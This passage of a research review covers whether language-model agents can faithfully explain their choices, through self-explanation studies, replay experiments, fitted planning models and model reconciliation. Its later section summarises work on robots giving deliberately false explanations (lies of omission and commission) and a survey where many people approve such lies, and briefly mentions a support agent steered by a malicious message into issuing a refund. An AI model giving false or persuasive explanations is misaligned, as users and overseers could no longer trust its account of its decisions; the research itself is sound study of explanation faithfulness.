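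## Can a language-model agent say why it did not do something else?

Suppose the agent on the briefcase errand takes out the paycheck, and the user asks why it didn't just leave with the briefcase as it was. There is no planning model to restrict and solve again, but the user still has three options:

- **Ask the model.** It generates a reason, for instance that the paycheck would otherwise go to the office too.
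- **Change the input.** The user repeats the errand with the paycheck in a drawer and checks whether the agent still tries to take it out of the briefcase.
- **Force the foil.** The user restores the situation just before the action, makes the agent leave with the briefcase as it is, and lets it continue from there.

Asking an agent why it didn't do something else produces a claim that still needs checking. Changing the input shows whether the action depends on a particular fact. Forcing the agent to take the alternative (the foil) shows what happens next, but not why the agent didn't choose it. For an optimal planner, those consequences also explain the choice, because the planner selects plans by their cost. But a language-model agent might remove the paycheck out of habit, even if leaving it in would have ruined the errand.

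When an optimal planner solves the restricted model, its result holds for every plan that meets the constraint, whereas running an agent again gives only one sample of that agent's behavior in one environment.

### Asking the model

One way to judge an explanation is by its simulatability, or how much it helps an observer predict what the system will do in changed circumstances. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures this for 18 models on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets. A typical question describes a patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol, and asks whether the patient has heart disease. The model answers and explains its answer. Another language model, the predictor, then predicts the first model's answer to a case that differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

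The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it delivers 6 of the 20 possible percentage points, a gain of 30%.

On 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised the five predictors' average accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The gain was 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, its answer was to swerve. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading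 that all five predictors got the new case wrong.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families, a model's own explanations were more useful than the replacements, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They interpret this as evidence that models know things about themselves that an outside observer does not.

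The advantage is small, however. The GPT-5 models' own explanations produced 35.9% of the possible improvement, and explanations from other models produced 31.7%, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply. The rest may not come from knowledge of the particular decision either. A model that strongly associates age with heart disease will tend to use age in its answers and mention it in its explanations, even if it has no access to how it reached a given answer.

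### When explanations don't help

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for unexpected behaviour in open-ended conversations. Its system collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users. A language model flags anything odd, and an agent then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The old names suggested a minimum and maximum that the code didn't enforce.

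Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain such behaviour. Five other models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether a given edit would change it. The explanations didn't improve these predictions. The researchers then trained the two Qwen models on tens of thousands of explanations from their system's investigations. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific edits that often had no effect. The strong predictors could already infer a lot from the conversation, so relying on a wrong explanation could reduce their accuracy more.

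The untrained models also did badly on a more direct question. After judging who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, they were asked whether their verdict would change if the user hadn't first given an opinion. Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes and Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no, whether or not the opinion had mattered. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models to predict the measured effects of edits to other prompts. After training, Qwen3-8B answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. Qwen3.5-397B still answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

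A model can therefore learn to predict its own behaviour better, but this doesn't seem to require self-knowledge. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed.

### Why the studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the tasks. In a question about heart disease, only a few listed features can matter, and an explanation can name them. They chose the behaviour in their own study because it was surprising, so the usual reasons were less likely to apply. A model asked about its coding mistake has no obvious cause to mention, and few people would think of the parameter names as the cause.

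How much explanations help also depends on the strength of the predictor. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested explanations of answers to general-knowledge questions. The explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy at predicting the answers by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. They also helped people predict the answers. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were not the strongest available, which may have increased the gain they measured. But predictor strength can't fully explain the disagreement, because the untrained models' explanations in the other study didn't help weak predictors either.

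Whether the explanation comes before or after the answer may also matter. In another paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth used questions about short passages. Explanations written after the answer raised prediction accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before it raised accuracy by 18 to 24. Karvonen and colleagues asked for explanations after the answer, so those explanations may have helped less than reasoning written beforehand would have. However, Hong and Roth's study of general-knowledge questions found hardly any difference between explanations written before and after the answer.

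The results on self-knowledge conflict less than they seem to, because Mayne and colleagues compared explanations, whereas Karvonen and colleagues compared predictions from models trained to make them. A small advantage from self-knowledge could exist in one setting and not in the other.

### Naming the change that would matter

A user can also ask what would have had to be different for the model to choose the foil. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models, ranging from 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, could answer this kind of question. Each model labelled a text, for instance as a positive or negative film review, tried to reverse that label with the smallest edit it could make, and then labelled the edited text. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size was associated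 with a 12-percentage-point increase in the success rate.

This may partly reflect a better grasp of the task rather than better self-knowledge. If a model replaces "moving" with "dull" in a film review, almost any other model would change its label too. When told to identify the main evidence for their label before editing, the models made edits that more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but these edits didn't reverse the label more reliably. An explanation can therefore seem more sensible to a reader without describing the model any better.

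Nearly all of this evidence on self-explanation comes from single answers rather than long agent runs. Karvonen and colleagues included transcripts of agents using tools, but these made up only about 9% of their prompts. An agent that has to explain step 12 after finishing step 60 also has the later steps in its prompt, so it may give a reason that fits how the run turned out rather than what it knew at step 12.

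### Changing the input

Changing the input can reveal a cause missing from the model's own account. In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, so the show's position had mattered much more than its fame.

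A single changed response could have been chance, so the researchers collected 30 responses to each version. For agents, *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) instead proposes saving the random draws from the original run and reusing them with the edited request, so that any change in the action comes from the edit. This only works if the user has access to the model's sampling process.

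Even a factor that reliably changes the output may not be a good explanation for it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after minor rewording. The rewording caused the change, but we wouldn't normally call it a reason for choosing Anna.

### One verb and a tool call

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, changed one word in requests to an agent with a coding tool. When asked to "write" a function, the model calls the tool, but when asked to "discuss" the same function, it replies in text. The researchers built 500 such pairs for each of seven models, using several verbs of each kind. They kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, so the experiment shows that one word can change the decision but not how often it does.

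They then looked for the decision in the hidden states of Qwen3-8B. They copied the hidden state at one layer, just before the response begins, from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt, and the model called the tool in every test pair. They also averaged the difference between the two states over 300 pairs. Adding this average to the hidden states of the "discuss" prompts made the model call the tool every time, and subtracting it from those of the "write" prompts prevented every call.

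The same intervention had a weaker effect in long conversations with many tools. Subtracting it stopped 37% of the tool calls, and adding it caused a call at 70% of the points where the agent would have replied in text. A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

The model tended to call the tool by default. With a neutral request, the average probability of a tool call was already 85%. "Write" largely left this default in place, while a verb such as "discuss" suppressed it, lowering the probability to 0.4%. The default came mainly from the part of the prompt that shows the format of a tool call, and without that part the model almost never called the tool. When the researchers switched off the five internal features that contributed most to the suppression, the model called the tool for 25.5% of the "discuss" requests. The other six models showed the same general pattern.

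The two contrastive questions therefore have different answers. The word "discuss" is a good explanation of why the agent replied in text rather than calling the tool. When the agent called the tool rather than replying in text, the main reason was that the prompt made a tool call the default and nothing in the request prevented it. An explanation that cited only the needs of the task would omit that default.

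Gong and colleagues studied only whether the model calls a tool, not which tool it chooses or whether the call is useful. Replacing "write" with "discuss" also changes what the user wants, so it is more like changing a planning model's goal than changing a fact about the starting state.

Their method also depended on changing the model's hidden states, not just reading them. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that only read a model's internal activity, and none helped it predict the effects of edits. One tool describes that activity in words, but its descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

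### Forcing the foil

To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, researchers can restart it from the middle of a run. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with agents working for a simulated online shop. The agents looked up orders, worked out compensation, issued refunds and sent emails. The study used 62 failed runs with an average of 66 steps, all on tasks that the same agent had failed repeatedly. For each run, another language model read the whole log, was told only that the run had failed, and proposed one different action at one step. The test then worked as follows:

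1. A program repeats the recorded actions up to that step and checks that every result matches the original exactly.
2. It carries out the proposed action in place of the agent's own.
3. The same agent continues from there to the end, five separate times.
4. The program restores the same point again, repeats the agent's original action, and has the agent continue five more times.

The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one. The comparison is necessary because agents sometimes recover by chance. When the program repeated the original action at a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, although every recorded run had failed.

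Canale and Soulis tested 13 models as advisers. The models' proposals raised the success rate by 32.3 percentage points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 51.3 percentage points (Grok 4.7). None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In five of the 62 runs, no model's proposal led to a success.

So in many of these runs, a foil was much better than what the agent did, which can't happen with an optimal planner. But the study selected failed runs, and the advisers were trying to repair them, so the results don't show how often a puzzled user's suggestion would improve on an agent's choice.

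The run on which the advisers disagreed most shows what the method can and can't explain. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the correct refunds, but its email to the customer was incomplete. The table shows how many of the five continuations succeeded.

| Forced action | Advisers | With the forced action | With the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
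| Send a different email at step 43 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Look up one order at step 34 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 at step 42 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The larger refund made success impossible because the amounts had to be correct to the cent. In the comparison for that row, the agent repeated its original refund and continued, and it completed the task three times out of five, so it must have sent an adequate email in most of those runs. If the user asks why it didn't send a better email in the recorded run, the answer may be chance in the sampling.

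### What a rerun leaves open

Five continuations are too few for a firm conclusion. A difference of three successes to none could easily be chance, and if all five fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). More runs would narrow this range but would still only measure how well this agent handles the foil.

Suppose we force the agent on the briefcase errand to carry everything to the office, including the paycheck. An optimal planner would find the longer plan, which includes a trip home to take out the paycheck, so the user would see that the foil works but takes more steps. An agent that never tries going home would fail every time, and the user might wrongly conclude that the foil makes the errand impossible.

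The user also has to choose the right step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a malicious message, decides to issue a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issues the refund only carries out a decision made one step earlier. Shah's method reruns the agent from each step to see whether the outcome changes. Rerunning from an early step also reruns every later one, so even an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the last step from which a rerun still changes the outcome. Shah has tested this only on artificial cases with known causes.

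Restoring the earlier situation can also be difficult. For agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports that a replay sometimes diverges from the saved run, for instance because of timing. The researchers retried each failed replay up to three times and excluded those that still failed.

Errors of this kind can also go unnoticed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the random-number sequence, and including it removed the differences. A fixed program rather than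 a language model chose the actions, and the final outcome was the same every time, so it isn't known how much such errors would affect an agent.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) report in *CausalFlow* that changing a step turned 42.7% of 1,299 failures into successes. But on three of their four sets of tasks, their system predicted the outcome of the changed step without carrying out the rest of the run. These predictions may be wrong in the same way as a model's explanation of its own behaviour.

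It is also harder to force a foil when an agent's actions have real effects. A program can reset a simulated shop and try another refund, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools for this reason. To force a foil for an agent that has already acted in the real world, someone would need a simulation of that world, and the accuracy of the answer would depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

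## Can an explicit model be recovered from a language-model agent, or required of it?

Rerunning an agent shows what an alternative leads to, but it doesn't give the user a model to examine. Model reconciliation needs one because it uses statements from the agent's model, M^R, to correct the human's model, M^H. A language-model agent comes without an M^R, so researchers have tried to get a substitute by reconstructing one from the execution trace, fitting a model to a system's behaviour, or having the language model write one before anyone acts.

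### Reconstructing the run from its log

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn an agent's log into a structured report and then into a short explanation:

1. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately.
2. For each step, it proposes which requirements the agent treats as settled, judging by the agent's next action.
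3. It also proposes what evidence the log contains for each requirement. Internal evidence comes from the agent's own text, such as its notes. External evidence comes from outside, such as the results of tool calls.
4. An ordinary program rejects every proposal that doesn't point to a suitable entry in the log, and labels each requirement by fixed rules.
5. A language model puts the report into words, with instructions to add nothing.

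There are eight possible labels:

| Treated as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

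In the first four rows, the agent's behaviour fits the evidence. The other four are mismatches.

Here is an invented example. A user asks an agent for a hotel that is near the station, costs under €100 and accepts dogs.

| Step | Result in the log | Next action | Near the station | Under €100 | Accepts dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for hotels near the station | Hotel Alma is 200 metres away | Open its price list | Externally grounded | Genuine gap | Genuine gap |
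| 2. Open the price list | A room costs €90 | Look up the price on another site | Externally grounded | Missed external evidence | Genuine gap |
| 3. Look up the price on another site | A room costs €90 | Recommend Hotel Alma as meeting all three conditions | Externally grounded | Externally grounded | Ungrounded |

The last label is useful because it warns the user that nothing in the log supports the statement about dogs, but it doesn't explain why the agent made it. The language model may have learned the hotel's policy from its training data or made it up, and the log would look the same either way. The mismatch in step 2 is also ambiguous, since the agent may have overlooked the price or been checking it.

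The labels also depend on what the agent writes down. If it had written "Hotel Alma accepts dogs" before answering, the requirement would count as self-grounded, and the mismatch would disappear without any new evidence.

Vineis and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it matches the log. An explanation can do this without identifying what produced the action. The framework uses the agent's next action to infer what the agent treats as settled, and has no access to the computation behind that action. Vineis and colleagues say that it can explain only what the log records, and they don't use it to judge whether the agent's answer is correct.

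They tested the framework on 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools. For 32 of these traces, a human annotator built a reference report directly from the log. The framework's reports matched 82% of the reference entries on average, while reports that the same language model wrote from a single prompt matched 6%. One wrong detail made a whole entry count as an error, so the 6% doesn't mean that nearly everything in those reports was false. The framework did worst, at 64%, on eight traces that offered little external evidence, because they consisted mainly of the agent's reasoning and showed no explicit calls to external tools.

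People also rated the final explanations. The table shows the share of favourable ratings, where "faithful" includes explanations that people found only partly faithful.

| Source of the explanation | Faithful to the log | Covers the essentials | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework's report | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Report from a single prompt | 87% | 48% | 55% |
| The log itself, with no report | 54% | 73% | 31% |

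A language model that wrote explanations directly from the log often covered the essentials but misdescribed what had happened. It produced no explanation for 99 of the 548 traces, some of which exceeded its input limit. A second language model rated explanations of over 400 traces and also scored the framework's higher, by 0.62 points on a four-point scale for overall quality. Its ratings for coverage differed by only 0.07 points. The human ratings cover only 12 questions, and nobody tested whether the explanations helped people predict what an agent would do next.

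Other researchers use logs to find faults. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model check logs against a list of rules, such as whether the agent chose the right tool, without telling the model whether the run had succeeded. Errors in tracking the current state were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. They also recommend linking each intention in the reasoning text to the action and tool result that followed, to make discrepancies visible.

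A report of this kind can show a user who assumed the agent had checked the hotel's policy on dogs that it hadn't. But the report describes one run rather than the task. It contains no preconditions, effects or costs, so a planner can't use it to work out what would have happened with a different hotel.

### Fitting a model to behaviour

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) shows how to obtain preconditions and costs from a system whose model people cannot read. The model may be a neural network or a simulator, but a program must be able to try out actions in it. The user supplies concepts, such as "there is a skull on the left", and a classifier learns to recognise each one in the system's states.

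Their main example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the character has to jump over a skull to reach a key. If the user asks why the character doesn't walk left instead, the program tries that move, and it fails. The program then lists the concepts absent at that moment, for example "no skull on the left", "holding the key" and "on a ladder". It samples nearby states and crosses off any concept that is absent from a state where walking left works. If the character can walk left without holding the key or being on a ladder, only "no skull on the left" remains, and the program explains that walking left requires it. If no concept remains, the user's vocabulary is too small to explain the failure.

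If a foil works but costs more than the agent's plan, the program looks for a lower bound on the cost. In a modified version of the game, attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

The resulting model only has to be right near the plan and the foil. If C(s) is the set of the user's concepts that hold in state s, and T(s, a) is the state that follows when action a runs in s, then the symbolic version of the action, a_C, has to satisfy

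a_C(C(s)) = C(T(s, a))

for the states in that region, and has to cost the same as the real action. This is much easier than describing the whole game.

The program also estimates how likely each explanation is to be correct. A true precondition holds in every state where the action works. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that an irrelevant concept holds in those states as often as in any others, with probability p. So if the classifier makes no mistakes, each state where the action works and the concept holds multiplies the odds that the concept is a precondition by 1/p. Ten such states raise the odds about a thousandfold if the concept holds half the time, but by only 11% if it holds 99% of the time. This is why one of the program's explanations had a confidence of just 0.51, although it was correct and the program had ruled out all the alternatives.

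In a study with 20 graduate students per condition, 19 preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to one that only named the failed action. When the explanation was about cost, 16 preferred one that mentioned the relevant concepts to a list of each step's cost. In another test, students played a version of the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban* in which they had to turn on a switch first. Those who received explanations that used concepts finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who saw a picture with the important regions highlighted. The highlighted regions included the switch, but players still had to guess what to do with it. The test had no group without explanations, and the researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants hadn't reported looking at the explanations.

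Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter of their later book to this approach, including how to acquire new vocabulary. The method assumes that the agent has a model of the task and uses it soundly to choose actions. With a language-model agent, unlike in the games, this is a problem because the program can only sample the environment. In a simulated shop, it could try refunds in many situations and learn that they work only after delivery. That would explain why refunding an order earlier, as a user suggested, would fail. But this is a rule of the shop, and the agent may have waited for some other reason.

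### Having the language model write the planning model

The problem disappears if a language model first writes a planning model and a planner then uses it to choose the actions. In that case M^R exists and determines the plan, so foils, hypothetical plans and model reconciliation all work as before. Something still has to carry out the plan in order, which even Oota and colleagues' executors didn't guarantee. The more basic question is how often the planning model is correct.

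*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 106 problems from four domains. The language model received a description in ordinary language that left out preconditions and effects, and wrote the whole PDDL task. It could check the syntax, run a planner and ask another language model whether the plan made sense. The researchers then ran each plan in a simulation of the real task.

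| Method | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan failed in the task | Plan worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no check of the plan's sense | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, text plan without PDDL | – | – | 27 | 79 |

With the full set of tools, the language models produced more working plans by writing a planning model than by writing a text plan. The fourth column matters most for explanation because it shows the cases where the planner found a plan that was valid in the written model but failed in the task. In one domain, where a robot arm moves rings between pegs, the language models often omitted the rule that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another. Checking whether the plan made sense raised DeepSeek's success rate in that domain from 40% to 93%.

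Laule and colleagues ran each method once per problem. The language model they used to translate plans into the simulator's actions failed on about 2% of correct plans, so it may have caused a few of the failures. A working plan also doesn't prove that the model behind it is right, because the model could be wrong about an action the plan doesn't use. That mistake would surface only when a user asked about the action.

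Other studies count a problem as solved if the planner finds any plan in the generated model. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) reached average solve rates of 95% and 93% with two language models. But on Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain with 109 preconditions and effects, the rates were only 47% and 33%. The model with the 33% rate had recovered over 90% of Barman's preconditions and effects, so a few omissions can make most problems unsolvable.

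Other omissions have the opposite effect. Suppose a language model writes a planning model for the briefcase errand in which carrying the briefcase moves the dictionary the agent has just packed, but not the other contents. The planner finds a two-step plan, to pack the dictionary and go to the office, and the problem counts as solved, although the paycheck in the briefcase would also end up at the office. Liu and colleagues stop revising a model once a planner finds a plan for their test problem, so their procedure could accept a model with a mistake like this.

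If the user asks why the plan doesn't take out the paycheck, the planner adds that action and finds that it makes the plan one step longer. This comparison is correct for the written model and gives the real reason for the plan, but it is bad advice. Calling the planner again or using a validator wouldn't help, because both use the same mistaken model.

An explanation from a wrong model is therefore useful only if someone can discover the mistake. The user is more likely to find it here than in a text plan, because the effect is missing from a specific place in a short file. If they add the effect, the planner will take out the paycheck. But they need a reason to look, and they have to know PDDL or receive a good translation.

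*SPAR* (2025), a study of planning models for drones, describes a test that checks whether plans from the generated model run in the true one, and whether plans from the true model run in the generated one. The first check would expose the missing effect if it included the goal. The second matters for contrastive questions because a language model may also invent a precondition, and the planner would then wrongly report that a foil is impossible.

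Both directions need a correct model to compare with, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, points out that nobody has one for a new domain. The survey also shows that a syntax check can mislead. On Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark, more than 96% of the PDDL that language models wrote had valid syntax, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning.

Language models have improved a great deal since then, but they still produce usable files that are wrong. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave the language model a correct list of actions and had it write only the starting state, goal and objective. They accepted a result only if a planner solved it, a validator approved the plan and a language model found no conflict with the description. Even with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, these checks often accepted results that didn't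 match the reference. Some differences may be harmless, but a wrong objective would make every answer of the form "your way costs more" unreliable, because the planner would be comparing the wrong costs.

A language model can also write a formal goal for a request that the planning model cannot express. In Balyo and colleagues' test, 45 of the 90 requests could not be stated with the available facts and objects, so the correct response was to decline. Each of the six models still wrote a formal goal for two to four of these requests. An earlier prompt led to many more such errors, until the researchers added examples of requests to decline.

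### Guessing what the user believes

Even with a correct M^R, model reconciliation needs M^H. The wheelchair-mounted robot arm in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* avoids the need for a full model of the user by starting from a question such as "why can't you grasp the apple?" A language model extracts the action and the object, then looks for them in the robot's records. The search can reveal five kinds of misunderstanding:

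| What the user wrongly assumes | Example |
|---|---|
| The robot knows this kind of object | It has no entry for a pineapple |
| The robot has located the object | It knows mugs but hasn't found the purple one |
| The robot can perform the action | Nobody has trained it to cut apples |
| The robot can perform the action now | It isn't holding the thermos it should pour from |
| The robot can't perform the action | It can in fact grasp the apple |

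The user can also reject the explanation. If the robot's records show an open drawer and the user replies that it is closed, the program can correct the records instead of correcting the user. Sometimes it suggests moving the wheelchair to give the camera a better view.

The researchers tested the parts of this system on 40 recorded situations, with three runs each. It correctly explained missing objects in all runs and unmet preconditions in 79%, and 78% of its suggestions for recovery were right. A language model given the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse, so the explanations depended on having those records. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's database, such as "ikea_bagganas", the product name of a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised the score for unmet preconditions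 from 79% to 92%, but the researchers wrote it after looking at the failures on the same situations.

This is an easier problem than original model reconciliation. The user's question shows roughly what they expect, and the system only has to explain why one action isn't available, rather than find corrections that make a whole plan optimal in the user's eyes. The researchers also used a small language model, with 24 billion parameters, and haven't yet tested the system with its intended users.

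*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* proposes a second way to notice a misunderstanding. The robot can start the conversation when the user does something that contradicts its expectations, without waiting to be asked.

A more ambitious idea is to use a language model in place of M^H and ask it how a person would see the robot's behaviour. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tried this with GPT-4 on 20 short descriptions of robots in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*. GPT-4 judged whether an observer would find the behaviour explicable, legible, predictable or deliberately ambiguous. Its answers were close to those of 100 human participants.

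The researchers then added a sentence stating that the observer couldn't see the robot. The right answer was now "can't say", but GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 cases. In a similar test with a blurred video of the Fetch robot, 15 of 20 people answered correctly. A substitute for M^H has to represent what the observer could know about the behaviour, but GPT-4's answers apparently reflected only the behaviour itself. Verma and colleagues also found that GPT-4's answers changed between repeated runs, but this is weaker evidence because they had set the sampling to be highly random.

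GPT-4 is an old model, so its failures don't show how current models would perform. Vineis and colleagues more recently collected ratings of explanations from people and a language model. Of the 23 explanations written directly from the log, people gave 22% a favourable overall rating, while the model gave 83% one. Across all three types of explanation, the model identified only 11 of the 33 that people had found unsatisfactory.

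The language model did much better when it compared an explanation with the framework's structured report, flagging 14 of the 16 explanations that people had judged unfaithful to the log. Language models may therefore be more reliable at checking text against a written record than at estimating how people will receive it. For model reconciliation, this is a reason to ask users what they believe, or to let them object as the wheelchair robot does, rather than rely on a language model's estimate of their beliefs.

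## What is lost when an explanation is not tied to an explicit model?

Suppose a user watches the Fetch robot pick up a block, tuck in its arm and drive off, and asks, "Why did you tuck your arm before moving?" A planner answers from its model, M^R, in which moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and tucking achieves both. Now suppose a language-model agent with only a text plan controls the same robot in the same room. The table compares the two, using invented examples of answers the text-only agent might generate.

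| Property | What the planning model guarantees | Text-only agent's answer (invented) | How to check that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is valid | Each action can run in turn, and the block ends up at location 2 | "These steps will get the block there." | Carry out the plan |
| No better plan exists | No plan costs less than 4 | "It was the quickest safe way." | Look for a better plan, though finding none proves nothing |
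| What the foil would have led to | Without tucking, Fetch can't move, so no plan reaches the goal | "I would have tipped over." | Try it in a simulation or with the robot |
| The explanation contains nothing irrelevant | One correction is enough: moving requires a tucked arm | "I wanted to keep my balance and not scratch the door frame." | Change one circumstance at a time and repeat the task |
| Answers to different questions agree | All the answers come from the same model | "I could have left my arm out." (to a later question) | Ask many questions and compare the answers |
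| A correction applies to all later plans | A change to the model affects every plan made from it | "Understood. I won't tuck my arm again." | Watch what the agent does next time |

The planner's answers can cover every possible plan because the model lists every action. Fetch has to pick up the block, move and put it down. Moving requires a tucked arm, which only the tuck action provides, so every plan needs at least four actions. The explanation "the quickest safe way" is not tied to a list of possible actions or a definition of "safe".

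Some of the checks in the last column still work quite well. If the agent mentions the door frame, we can repeat the task in a room without a door. If it still tucks its arm every time, the door frame wasn't needed for the decision. Comparing answers with behaviour is less conclusive. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) points out that a mismatch shows that something other than the stated reason was at work, but a model can act consistently with its explanation and still have reached its answer in another way.

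The two agents differ most when someone wants to correct them. Suppose engineers fit a counterweight that lets Fetch drive with its arm out, although its torso still has to be low. For the planner, they delete one precondition from the model. It may still choose to tuck, because tucking lowers the torso at the same cost as crouching, but the engineers can find this reason in the model and raise the cost of tucking if it is a nuisance. For the text-only agent, they can add a sentence to the prompt, but the correction lasts only as long as the sentence stays there, and nothing guarantees that the language model will act on it.

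### The rule that keeps explanations truthful

An explanation is complete if the plan is optimal in the human's corrected model, whether or not the corrections are true. Chakraborti and colleagues keep explanations truthful with a separate rule that allows only edits that agree with M^R.

Without that rule, the planner could tell the user that the corridor is too narrow for an outstretched arm. In the user's updated model, moving down this corridor would require a tucked arm, and the robot's plan would be optimal. This false explanation is as complete and as short as the true one, but it would later lead the user to wrongly expect Fetch to keep its arm out in a wide hall.

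Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* studies what happens when designers deliberately leave the robot's model, M^R, out of explanations. Its "persuasion process" starts with only the plan and the human's model, M^H, and looks for any model in which the plan is optimal. The plan also no longer has to be a good one in M^R.

In their example, a robot takes a detour to photograph a swimming pool because rubble blocks the direct routes. The shortest true explanation has to mention rubble in two places, but a single lie would also justify the detour. The robot could deny that there is a door to the pool, which they call a lie of omission because it removes something from the robot's model. Or it could falsely claim that there is rubble in front of the door, which is a lie of commission.

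A planner lies like this only if someone programs it to. Lying also takes more computation. If the robot's model has 20 statements and the user's model lacks three of them, a search for a truthful explanation has 2^3 = 8 possible models to consider. A search that allows lies can add or remove any of the 20 statements, so it has 2^20, or about a million. A language model, by contrast, can generate a false sentence as easily as a true one, without anyone having programmed it to lie.

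Even with the rule, the planner passes on any mistakes in M^R. Sreedharan and colleagues note that explanations from a model fitted after the fact are arguably a form of lie, because the agent never used that model to make its decision. But they reserve the word "lie" for information the agent knows to be false.

People don't always object to false explanations. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) surveyed 147 people about a rescue team in which one member gives a teammate a false but shorter explanation for a route. About 60% of those who imagined telling this lie to a robot approved. Approval largely disappeared when the teammate would later find out, unless the teammate was a robot.

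The survey also asked about an explanation that was true of the building but had played no part in planning the route. Only 15% of participants with a human teammate objected, and support was even stronger when a robot gave the explanation. Many people therefore seem content with a true statement that isn't the real reason. But these participants knew the facts and knew that the explanation helped the team, while someone questioning a text-only agent usually knows neither.

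### Making contradictions compatible

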